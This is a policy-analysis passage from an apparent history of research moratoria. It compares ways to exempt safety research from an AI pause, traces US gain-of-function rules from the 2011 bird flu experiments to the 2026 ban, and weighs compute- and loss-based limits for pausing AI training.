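Governments could refuse an exemption, cap it, require outside approval for each project, or limit researchers to existing models.

| Design | What safety researchers could do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Only what the pause leaves open to everyone | The pause ends with little learned |
| Capped exemption | Anything they call safety research, up to a fixed share of compute | Companies fill the share with work that also improves capabilities |
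| Prior approval by outsiders | Projects that a review board has accepted | The board is slow, or too close to the companies |
| Existing models only | Study and use models above a certain age, or ones already on sale | Researchers miss dangers that appear only in newer models |

A pause with no exemption is the easiest to enforce. Under the temporary pause that AI Futures Project describes, outside researchers could presumably still buy access to existing models and test them, but nobody inside a company could train a new model to test an idea. That may be tolerable for a few months while officials work out better rules. Over decades, a pause with no exemption would defeat one of the main reasons for stopping, unless it banned only research that advances capabilities, as the treaty by Scher and colleagues does.

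A capped exemption limits how much harm false labels can do. AI Futures Project would begin by requiring companies to use at least 5% of their compute for safety research, a share small enough to be acceptable even if all of it improved capabilities. It would raise the share to perhaps 25% if this produced good safety results without much progress in capabilities. Because the 5% is a minimum, the rule protects the slowdown only if a limit on the company's other research also holds. Any increase in such a cap is easy to track, as it was with the methyl bromide exemption, because someone has to change a number.

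The group would police the safety share mainly by requiring companies to publish their results and nearly all their code, apart from approved exceptions such as details of a model's architecture. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. This cleverly avoids having to judge a project's purpose, but it changes only who benefits from capabilities research. A published discovery could speed up every company at once, including Chinese companies that the rule doesn't cover. The requirement may also drive away the best safety work, because a company will not want to run experiments on its real training code if it has to reveal that code. Companies could instead give the compute to outside safety nonprofits, which would at least separate the people who choose the projects from those who profit from a better model.

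Prior approval suits research that is both valuable and risky, such as training a new model to see whether a safety method still works on it. Reviewers could apply much of the court's test before anyone uses the compute, and could set conditions on what happens to the results. A competent board would need perhaps a few weeks to review the project in the table. But a leading company may run thousands of experiments, and few people outside the companies know enough to review them. Approval therefore works best for a small number of large projects, with a cap for smaller ones. The board would also need a fast route for emergencies. A company that catches its model attacking other computers should not have to wait a month to test a fix. It could report afterwards, as countries do when they use methyl bromide in an emergency.

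Limiting researchers to existing models would mean checking dates instead of judging the purpose of the research. One version is AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for models used in AI research. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton would allow only models the company has released to the public, but says this would not slow AI enough by itself. Anyone can check a release date, but Brinton's rule might tempt a company to release a model too early so that its own staff could use it.

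Both versions still need a decision about whether to exempt safety work. Someone has to test a new model before its release, and a monitor may have to be as capable as the model it monitors. AI Futures Project would ideally allow newer models for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these exceptions if companies gamed them. Its fallback is to give safety research a published share of compute and forbid AI-driven safety research on the remaining compute.

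Safety researchers restricted to existing models could still discover more efficient training methods, which could then be used on the next model. In a slowdown of about a year, a small, capped allowance for safety research on older models would probably do little to weaken the slowdown. A halt lasting decades would need stricter rules. Safety researchers could still study existing models freely, but a board would have to approve any project likely to produce better training methods, which would delay some projects that would make AI safer.

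## Defining gain-of-function research

A rule against research likely to produce something dangerous requires someone to predict the result before the work begins. American officials have been trying to write such a rule for gain-of-function research since 2014. An official question-and-answer document (U.S. Government, 2014) defined that term as "any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity". Read literally, this includes giving bacteria a gene so that they make insulin. The dispute is about a much smaller group of experiments, which might make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Officials have defined that group in several ways, and each time experts have disagreed about whether the definition was too broad or too narrow.

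### The 2011 bird flu experiments

According to KFF Health News' *Federal Moratorium Lifted on Funding to Make Germs More Lethal*, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced in 2011 that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus more contagious in ferrets, which researchers use as a model for how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier led the Dutch team and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the American one. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters of the work said it proved that H5N1 could start a pandemic and showed health officials which mutations to look for. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape or that someone would copy it.

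In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They would still test how well natural strains spread. The pause was meant to be short but lasted a year, as Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Its scope caused little argument because it covered one virus and one result, and the leaders of the main laboratories doing the work had signed it. In 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began reviewing proposals for such work before funding them, but only for H5N1 and, a few months later, one other bird flu.

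### The 2014 funding pause

A series of accidents at federal laboratories revived the argument in the summer of 2014. One of them may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for projects "reasonably anticipated to confer attributes to influenza, MERS, or SARS viruses" that would give them "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route". Pathogenicity is the ability to cause disease, and MERS and SARS are lung diseases caused by coronaviruses that are often fatal.

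The pause did not cover tests on natural strains unless experts could expect the tests to strengthen the virus. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Officials encouraged researchers without federal funding to stop voluntarily. On paper, they only encouraged researchers with existing federal grants to do the same, but the NIH ordered some of them to stop.

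Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had long criticised the experiments, called the pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Many affected researchers did not know what work they could still do. Kawaoka told KPBS (2014) that his approved studies of H5N1 transmission would stop, but that he needed NIH guidance on whether the pause covered his other projects. A leading expert on the virus could not tell from the text which of his own experiments it covered, which suggests that the officials applying it had a great deal of discretion.

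### Why coverage depended on a forecast

The phrase "reasonably anticipated" avoids one weakness of a purpose exemption, because a researcher's motives make no difference. The pause still covers a team that wants only to understand a virus if experts would expect the virus to become more dangerous. Even the Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, missed this and described the pause as applying to projects in which "the intent of the research" was to strengthen a virus.

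But officials had to predict the result instead of asking about motive, and the text did not specify whose prediction counted or how likely the result had to be. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised HHS for still using the phrase without a standard for interpreting it.

The answer can also depend on whether officials assess each variant of a virus separately or the project as a whole. Suppose a laboratory plans to make 20 variants, each with an independent 2% chance of spreading more easily than the original virus. An expert considering any single variant would call that result unlikely. But the chance that at least one of the 20 spreads more easily is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and many people would reasonably anticipate an outcome with those odds. The pause could therefore cover the project under one assessment but not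 the other.

Researchers usually run gain-of-function experiments because they do not know what will happen, so an applicant can often honestly say that they expect no particular result. The applicant also tends to know the virus better than the official reading the application. The GPT-4 threshold in the 2023 letter on AI had a similar weakness.

### Which projects the pause stopped

The NIH first identified 18 affected projects, which the Congressional Research Service described as grants or contracts at 14 institutions. For comparison, it noted that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that funds most research of this kind, had made 1,008 grants in a year. The number of projects later rose to 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Over the following years the NIH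 granted exceptions to ten of them, all on flu or MERS, its director Francis Collins said in remarks quoted in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. He thought the other 11 were "probably obsolete" by the time the pause ended.

Several of the early exceptions were for work on mice. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so testing drugs and vaccines on them meant altering either the mice or the virus. Adapting a virus to mice makes it cause more disease in a mammal, which the pause forbade, although the change may make it no more dangerous to people and could make it less so. MERS was killing people in the Middle East at the time, and Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland told a meeting that this was "potentially the worst time" for a pause, as GBH reported in *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher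 at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told the same meeting that her order from the NIH also stopped surveillance of flu viruses already circulating, even though the announcement of the pause had expressly exempted most work on natural strains.

In December 2014 the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby argued that it was "reasonable and prudent" to end the pause for coronaviruses, because nobody was trying to make MERS or SARS more contagious in people. The day after scientists discussed this at a meeting, Frieman and others learned that they could continue their mouse experiments (KRCU, 2014), but Fouchier's flu work remained off limits.

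Inglesby argued that the risk was low, but the announcement allowed exceptions only for urgent need. The MERS outbreak made it possible to argue urgent need as well. A researcher planning a harmless experiment on a disease that was not in the news would have had no obvious way out of the pause. When a definition is too broad, officials may correct it by using an exemption written for emergencies. The number of exemptions is then a poor measure of how much dangerous work has restarted.

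The pause also stopped experiments without closing laboratories. Two of the halted projects kept their grants and spent the money on other research, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the HHS emergency preparedness office.

### The 2017 review framework

Officials had planned to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took them 38 months. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the government, started work within days of the announcement, at a meeting that was already scheduled (NSABB, 2014). A consultancy then produced a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried enough risk to need extra oversight.

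The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when HHS published its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research*, usually known as P3CO. The framework was broader than the pause because it covered any pathogen, but it set a much higher threshold for how dangerous the resulting pathogen had to be. Reviewers considered a project only if it was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen had to be both "likely highly transmissible and likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" in people and "likely highly virulent". An experiment that made a mild virus moderately harmful, or a deadly one slightly more contagious, could fail to meet one of these conditions.

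HHS excluded all naturally occurring pathogens, however dangerous. It also excluded surveillance, "including sampling and sequencing", which answered Schultz-Cherry's complaint. A third exclusion covered "activities associated with developing and producing vaccines", such as making fast-growing strains of flu. Manufacturers need these strains to produce enough doses, and they are often weaker in people than natural flu. But "associated with" is broad enough that a team strengthening a virus to see whether it defeats a vaccine could describe its work in the same words. The surveillance exclusion is safer in this respect, because collecting a virus and reading its genes does not alter it.

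The review was demanding, requiring a project to meet eight criteria, including sound science, justified risks, a capable laboratory and the absence of any equally effective method that was less risky. On the last of these, virologists faced a stricter test than whalers, because the International Court of Justice had declined to read such a condition into the whaling convention's research exemption.

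However, the review group saw only the proposals the funding agency sent it. For most of the relevant work, that agency was NIAID, whose staff had helped build the field and whose scientific reviewers had already judged the proposals worth funding. If NIAID decided that a dangerous result was not reasonably anticipated, nobody outside the agency looked at the project.

ASPR reports that the group reviewed four projects in all:

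| Referred | Project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Approved with changes |
| 2018 | Spread of bird flu viruses in mammals | Approved with changes |
| 2019 | Part of a network of flu research centres | NIAID removed the part that could create an enhanced pathogen |
| 2024 | Unpublished | NIAID funded none of it |

The 2014 pause had already halted both projects referred in 2018, so NIAID referred only two new projects in the years after the framework took effect. The group refused the risky part of each new project. HHS did not announce the first two approvals, and the public learned of them from an article in *Science* in February 2019. HHS also kept the reviewers' names secret.

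### The grant for work in Wuhan

The NIAID grant that paid for research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows how much depended on the agency's forecast. In 2014 NIAID began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study which bat coronaviruses might infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan institute, where scientists made hybrids from the genes of different bat viruses.

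In May 2016 NIAID staff wrote to EcoHealth that this work appeared to fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied that nobody had shown the original bat virus to infect people, and that similar hybrids made elsewhere had caused milder disease in mice. In July NIAID accepted that the work was not reasonably anticipated to produce a more dangerous virus, but it required the researchers to stop and report the result if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus.

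In one experiment, mice with a human version of the protein that the virus uses to enter cells became sicker from a hybrid than from the original virus. Lawrence Tabak, the NIH's principal deputy director, told Congress in October 2021 that the result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had not reported it promptly. EcoHealth answered that it had reported the data in 2018. Tabak also said that NIAID had not sent the project for review under the 2017 framework because it did not think the hybrids met the definition, as the bat viruses had not been shown to infect people.

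Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, argued that the work met the official definitions and that NIAID should have stopped it or sent it for review. Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, told the Senate in July 2021 that qualified staff "up and down the chain" had judged that it was not gain-of-function research. In 2024 Tabak told a House committee that the answer depended on the definition. He said the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense, but not in the sense that required special review.

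Fauci and Tabak had a reasonable case under the 2017 wording, which covered only viruses likely to spread widely in people and cause serious disease. Their case was weaker under the pause, which covered any expected increase in disease in mammals. NIAID also gave a weak reason for its forecast. It cited a lack of evidence that the bat viruses infected people, which offered little assurance because the project existed to find out which of them could. The condition about growth was a sensible response to this uncertainty because it replaced part of the forecast with a measurement. But it relied on the researchers to report promptly, and in 2023 the HHS inspector general found that the NIH had not monitored the grant effectively.

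This dispute is separate from the question of how COVID-19 began. The viruses in the published experiments are too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to have become it. Whether the pause covered a 2016 experiment depends on what people could reasonably have expected at the time.

### The Boston University experiment

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University described a hybrid of two versions of SARS-CoV-2. They had put Omicron's gene for the spike protein, which is on the virus's surface, into a strain from the start of the pandemic to find out why Omicron caused milder disease, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Debate erupts over necessity of ‘risky’ viral research*. In a type of mouse that is very sensitive to the virus, the early strain killed all the animals, the hybrid killed 80% and Omicron killed none.

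The experts agreed on these figures but disagreed about whether the team had made the virus more dangerous. The university pointed out that the hybrid was less deadly than the early strain, while critics said it was much deadlier than Omicron, the version then circulating. The 2017 framework covered pathogens "resulting from the enhancement" of another pathogen but did not specify which parent to compare a hybrid with. The mouse results did not settle the question either, because a virus that kills most of these mice kills a far smaller share of people.

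A second dispute was about money. Boston University said it had no duty to tell NIAID about the experiment because it had paid for the work itself. It also said its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work. NIAID grants had supported some of the team's earlier work and tools, and an NIAID official said the agency should have heard about the plans in advance. A rule that covers only federally funded work is hard to apply when a laboratory mixes money from several sources, as most large laboratories do.

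Other teams, including one that worked for the government, had altered coronaviruses in similar ways without causing an outcry, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). Karmella Haynes, a biomedical engineer on the NSABB, said in the same article that a policy covering all researchers, whoever funds them, would be ideal, but that how to enforce it was "beyond our charge".

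### Two readings of the record

Critics such as Ebright and Lipsitch think the rule was made largely ineffective by narrow definitions and by leaving referrals to NIAID, which was friendly to the research. The review group has received only two new referrals since 2017, strikingly few given how many teams study dangerous viruses. The work on hybrid viruses in Wuhan and Boston never reached it. The group refused the risky parts of both new projects, so the weak point was more likely NIAID's decision about what to send.

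Many virologists see the same history as the gradual correction of a bad definition. The 2014 pause had stopped work on mice during an outbreak and, in at least one case, routine surveillance. Few proposals could make a virus both highly contagious and highly deadly, so on this view a well-aimed rule should produce few referrals. Strict review could also have deterred researchers from proposing such work.

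The count of four reviews is not enough to tell which of these readings is right, because nobody outside the agency knows how many borderline proposals its staff considered and kept back. The screening may have been careful if they looked closely at 200 and found two, but probably not if they looked at only a handful. Publishing brief reasons for each borderline decision would have taken little effort and done much to settle the question.

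By the test used earlier in this history of moratoria, the change from the pause to the 2017 framework was mostly a revision. The government rewrote the text in public after a long risk assessment, although many of its scientific advisers worked in or near the field. The framework's use looks more like erosion, because the agency that wanted to fund the research applied an unclear phrase in private. The evidence of erosion is only suggestive because there is no count of borderline cases.

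### The 2024 policy

In March 2023 the NSABB recommended lowering the framework's thresholds and ending its blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work. The White House published a new policy in May 2024. Its strictest category covered research reasonably anticipated to produce a pathogen that could spread uncontrollably in people and cause "moderate to severe disease", a lower bar than "highly virulent". Research qualified based on its expected result, whatever the starting material, so altering a harmless virus could count. Natural strains stayed outside this category, and the policy's requirements were still a condition of federal funding. A second category covered less alarming changes to dangerous agents on a set list.

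The drafters also tried to define "reasonably anticipated". Relevant experts had to expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not need to be confident of it, but very unlikely outcomes did not count. The definition set no numerical threshold, so two experts could agree that a result had a 3% chance but disagree about whether 3% was trivial.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, so there is almost no record of whether its definition worked.

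### From the 2025 order to the 2026 ban

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ordered the suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covered work on any infectious agent or toxin if the work "could result in significant societal consequences" and would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes. These included making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which species it infects, making it resistant to treatment, weakening a vaccine's protection, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

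Nearly the same seven outcomes appear in the 2017 framework, where HHS told reviewers to take "extra care" over them. The 2025 order made these warning signs the core of a prohibition. It also omits a qualification from the item on disrupting immunity, which in 2017 called for extra care only when the disruption was "without clinical or agricultural justification".

"Seek or achieve" works badly as a limit on future research. Whether a team seeks an outcome depends on its intent, and nobody knows whether it will achieve the outcome until the experiment is over. If a team does not intend to make a more dangerous virus but probably will, the wording covers its work only after the virus exists.

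The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to write the full policy, but they missed the deadline. That month, Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky virology. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had briefly advised the NIH on the new policy, called the delay "very disappointing".

The suspensions also reached some research that looks much less risky. In 2025 agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) in the Chinese journal 科技导报. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also halted some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Making tuberculosis bacteria drug-resistant does fit one of the seven outcomes, and resistant tuberculosis is a serious disease. But laboratories study resistance so that doctors can detect it and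 choose a drug that still works.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) was issued on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It fixed the main flaw in the order by extending the ban to research that "has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes, so classifying a project again requires a forecast. It also created a category of "potential" dangerous research, which "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes. The government may fund such a project only after an independent body has confirmed that it is not the banned kind. Nobody has defined how much risk is "substantial", though the policy reuses the 2024 phrase "non-trivial likelihood" to explain when research "has the potential" for an outcome.

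In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the new policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier rules paused such work or required a review. Applying the wording of three of them to the same experiments shows how much their coverage has changed.

| Experiment | 2014 pause | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
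|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting flu viruses from poultry and reading their genes | Outside | Outside | Outside, because nobody alters the virus |
| Adapting the MERS virus to mice | Inside, until the NIH made exceptions | Outside, unless the result would probably be highly dangerous to people | Inside if it could do serious harm to society |
| Making tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a drug | Outside, because only three kinds of virus counted | Probably outside | Inside if it could do serious harm to society |
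| Combining two versions of SARS-CoV-2 | Probably inside, if the virus counted as a SARS virus | Disputed | Inside if it could do serious harm to society |

The scope of the 2026 policy depends almost entirely on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences". The drafters' examples include a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system, but also trade losses for an important farm product and the release of dangerous information. A cautious university could see a risk of one of these in many disease studies where a less cautious one could dismiss the risk as far-fetched.

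The policy is also unclear about useful research. It does not prohibit the development of "essential medical products and medical countermeasures". This exemption depends on the purpose of the research, much like the biological weapons treaty's exemption for protective work. According to a footnote, readers should weigh the medical benefit of research against its possible harm, but the table beside it lists dangerous gain-of-function research simply as "Prohibited". Officials could therefore disagree about whether the policy bans this research without exception or calls for a case-by-case judgement.

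Lipsitch, who is now at Stanford and still favours tighter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

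### Who decides now, and who is still outside

The 2026 policy's biggest improvement over its predecessors is in who makes the decision. NIAID's staff would no longer be the only people to see a borderline case. Researchers must state in writing whether their project could be dangerous gain-of-function research, and a university official certifies the answer. A university committee of at least five people analyses the risks of doubtful projects, and the funding agency checks every statement attached to a proposal it may fund. The independent body then gives its recommendation, normally within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers answered no, and it must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. Researchers or universities that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new grants for up to five years.

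Agency heads can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, in a declared health emergency or when a project is critical to national security. The faster review suits work like the 2014 MERS studies better than the old exception did, because an outside body still examines the project.

Federal policy still largely does not cover privately funded research. Universities that take federal money must now look for dangerous work that others pay for and report it to the government every year, which would probably have brought the Boston experiment to NIAID's attention. They are only "strongly encouraged" to stop such work. A company with no federal grants has no duty under the policy, though doing dangerous work may hurt its chances of getting a grant later. The 2025 order had called for a strategy on privately funded research, and for any legislation it needed, within 180 days. The 2026 policy's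 drafters acknowledged that stopping all such dangerous work would take a new law, and left the question to a working group.

The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" such as China. This would have ended the Wuhan grant without any argument over the meaning of gain-of-function. A project's location is much easier to check than a forecast of its results, but the ban also ends harmless projects, and the United States may learn less about outbreaks in those countries.

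The independent body was due by 18 October 2026. In early December, ASPR had listed no reviews. It planned to run the body through a federally funded research centre but was still promising further details of how it would work. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the 2025 suspensions stay in force until both the body and the agencies' detailed guidance exist. Researchers with suspended projects therefore have no one to convince that their work is safe, much like the fertility researchers whose review board closed in 1980. In 2014, by contrast, the first exceptions came within two months.

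## Defining what an AI pause would forbid

American officials have to forecast how dangerous an altered virus will be, because nobody can measure the danger until the virus exists. An AI rule based on compute can avoid some of this forecasting, since developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start it. But compute is only a rough guide to the finished model's abilities. Governments could instead base the rule on how well a model predicts text, which engineers measure as pretraining loss, or on the tasks it can complete.

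| Basis of the rule | What it measures | Earliest reliable answer | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic that goes into the model | Before training | The developer, or inspectors who can see its records or chips |
| Pretraining loss | Errors in predicting text | During pretraining | Anyone with the raw model and suitable test text |
| Capability | Success at tasks | After training, or on a partly trained model | The developer, or evaluators with good access |

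### Limits on training compute

Developers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate for training a simple language model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors who cannot see those figures could count chips instead. Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

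Proposals for an outright ban set the training limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose the lowest figure because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and too high a limit could be disastrous. The campaign group PauseAI chose 10²⁵. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed 10²⁷ in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, impose safety duties above such thresholds instead of a ban.

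| Proposal or law | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, lower limit | 10²² | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues, upper limit | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Ban, unless developers can guarantee safety |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety duties, including incident reports |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Ban |

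DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone could download in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The limit from Scher and colleagues would forbid training new models with that much compute. Aguirre's limit would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of these models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the count includes reinforcement learning. Since McCandlish said only "most", Anthropic's most capable models may have used more.

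McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated these figures, which companies usually keep secret. Therefore, only people who can see a developer's records or count its chips can easily check a compute limit.

### How a fixed compute limit loosens

Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. After *t* years, the compute needed to reach a given capability will have fallen by a factor of 3ᵗ, which is tenfold after about 2.1 years and a hundredfold after about 4.2. A run of 10²² FLOP, which Scher and colleagues would allow without approval, could by then produce a model as capable as one that took 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began.

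The assumed rate is close to a well-known 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, a training run at a fixed compute limit can achieve after 2.2 years what would have taken ten times the compute at the start. Across the plausible range, this takes 1.4 to 3.9 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a scale that combines many tests and found somewhat faster improvement.

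Both estimates may now be too low. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects it to speed up as AI does more of the research. A pause that also restricted research on algorithms would slow this progress, but a limit on compute alone would not.

Developers can also add abilities after pretraining. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining used 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Post-training now uses more compute and contributes more to what models can do. A company can use a large model to write training data for a small one (distillation), and the compute that produced the data may not count towards the small model's total.

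A careful definition can cover some of this. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Without such a clause, a company could train one model in ten stages of 9 × 10²³ FLOP each. Each stage would stay under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the total would be nine times the limit.

Running a finished model for longer is harder for a pause to cover. Many models now work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they often do better when they can write more, so a company can get better results from the same weights by using more compute on each answer. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several countries assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs when companies were already turning to this method. Aguirre would also limit the speed at which anyone may run a model to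 10²⁰ operations a second. That would constrain the largest systems, but a developer willing to wait could still run a model for weeks.

Governments could lower the compute limit as methods improve, but many more sites would then be able to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden sites eventually becomes unworkable. According to backslashN, publishing better algorithms is meant to be safe under AI Futures Project's Plan A because every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. BackslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure already undermines this plan.

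### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Engineers measure a raw pretrained model's loss on text it has not seen. They record the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token that came next. The loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the model's loss is the average over all the tokens. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. Perplexity expresses the same measurement as a number of equally likely tokens to choose between, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.

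A loss limit automatically accounts for better training methods, because a more efficient run reaches a lower loss with the same compute. Engineers can forecast loss quite well from small trial runs and stop a large run before it crosses the limit. Forecasts of a model's capabilities are much less reliable, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* explains.

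On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the whole industry use loss as a shared measure. He published OpenAI's own figures, although competitors can see from them how far the company has got. He expects more "transformative capabilities" when loss falls to around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. This passage appears in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

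Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Unlike the 2023 letter, the plan sets both a limit and a condition for moving past it.

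Companies cannot directly compare their losses per token, because they divide text into tokens differently. If a word contributes a total loss of 1.2, the loss per token is 1.2 when a company's software treats the word as one token and 0.6 when it splits the word in two. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so under a limit on loss per token, Anthropic's models would look closer to the threshold than they are. Measuring loss per character on the same text would largely fix this. The evaluators would have to keep the text secret, since a company could train on it to lower its loss or avoid training on its subject to keep its loss high.

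### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in return and described three drawbacks of limiting loss. One is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. His evidence includes the OpenAI models below. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists them with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests.

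| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. Low loss is good evidence that a model is at least fairly capable, but models with higher loss may also be capable.

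Kaplan also argues that companies could game the measure at almost no cost by training a model in a way that worsens its loss but not its abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns that letter a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any test text that contains a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but might disagree with the company about whether a new training objective or an unusual way of splitting text was a trick.

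Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to teach models bad behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A cap could make models less safe while hardly slowing their progress, though that depends on how much companies can gain from post-training alone.

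In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download. He estimated that models with the same loss still improved over time about half as fast as the best of these models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading companies, a loss cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly, since companies under a cap would put more effort into the training that remained legal.

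OpenAI's history suggests an even weaker effect at times. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. A cap slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. Loss has fallen much faster since GPT-5.3, so a cap would matter more now. The loss curve is imperfect evidence for both periods because OpenAI changed how it splits text and used only a small amount of test text.

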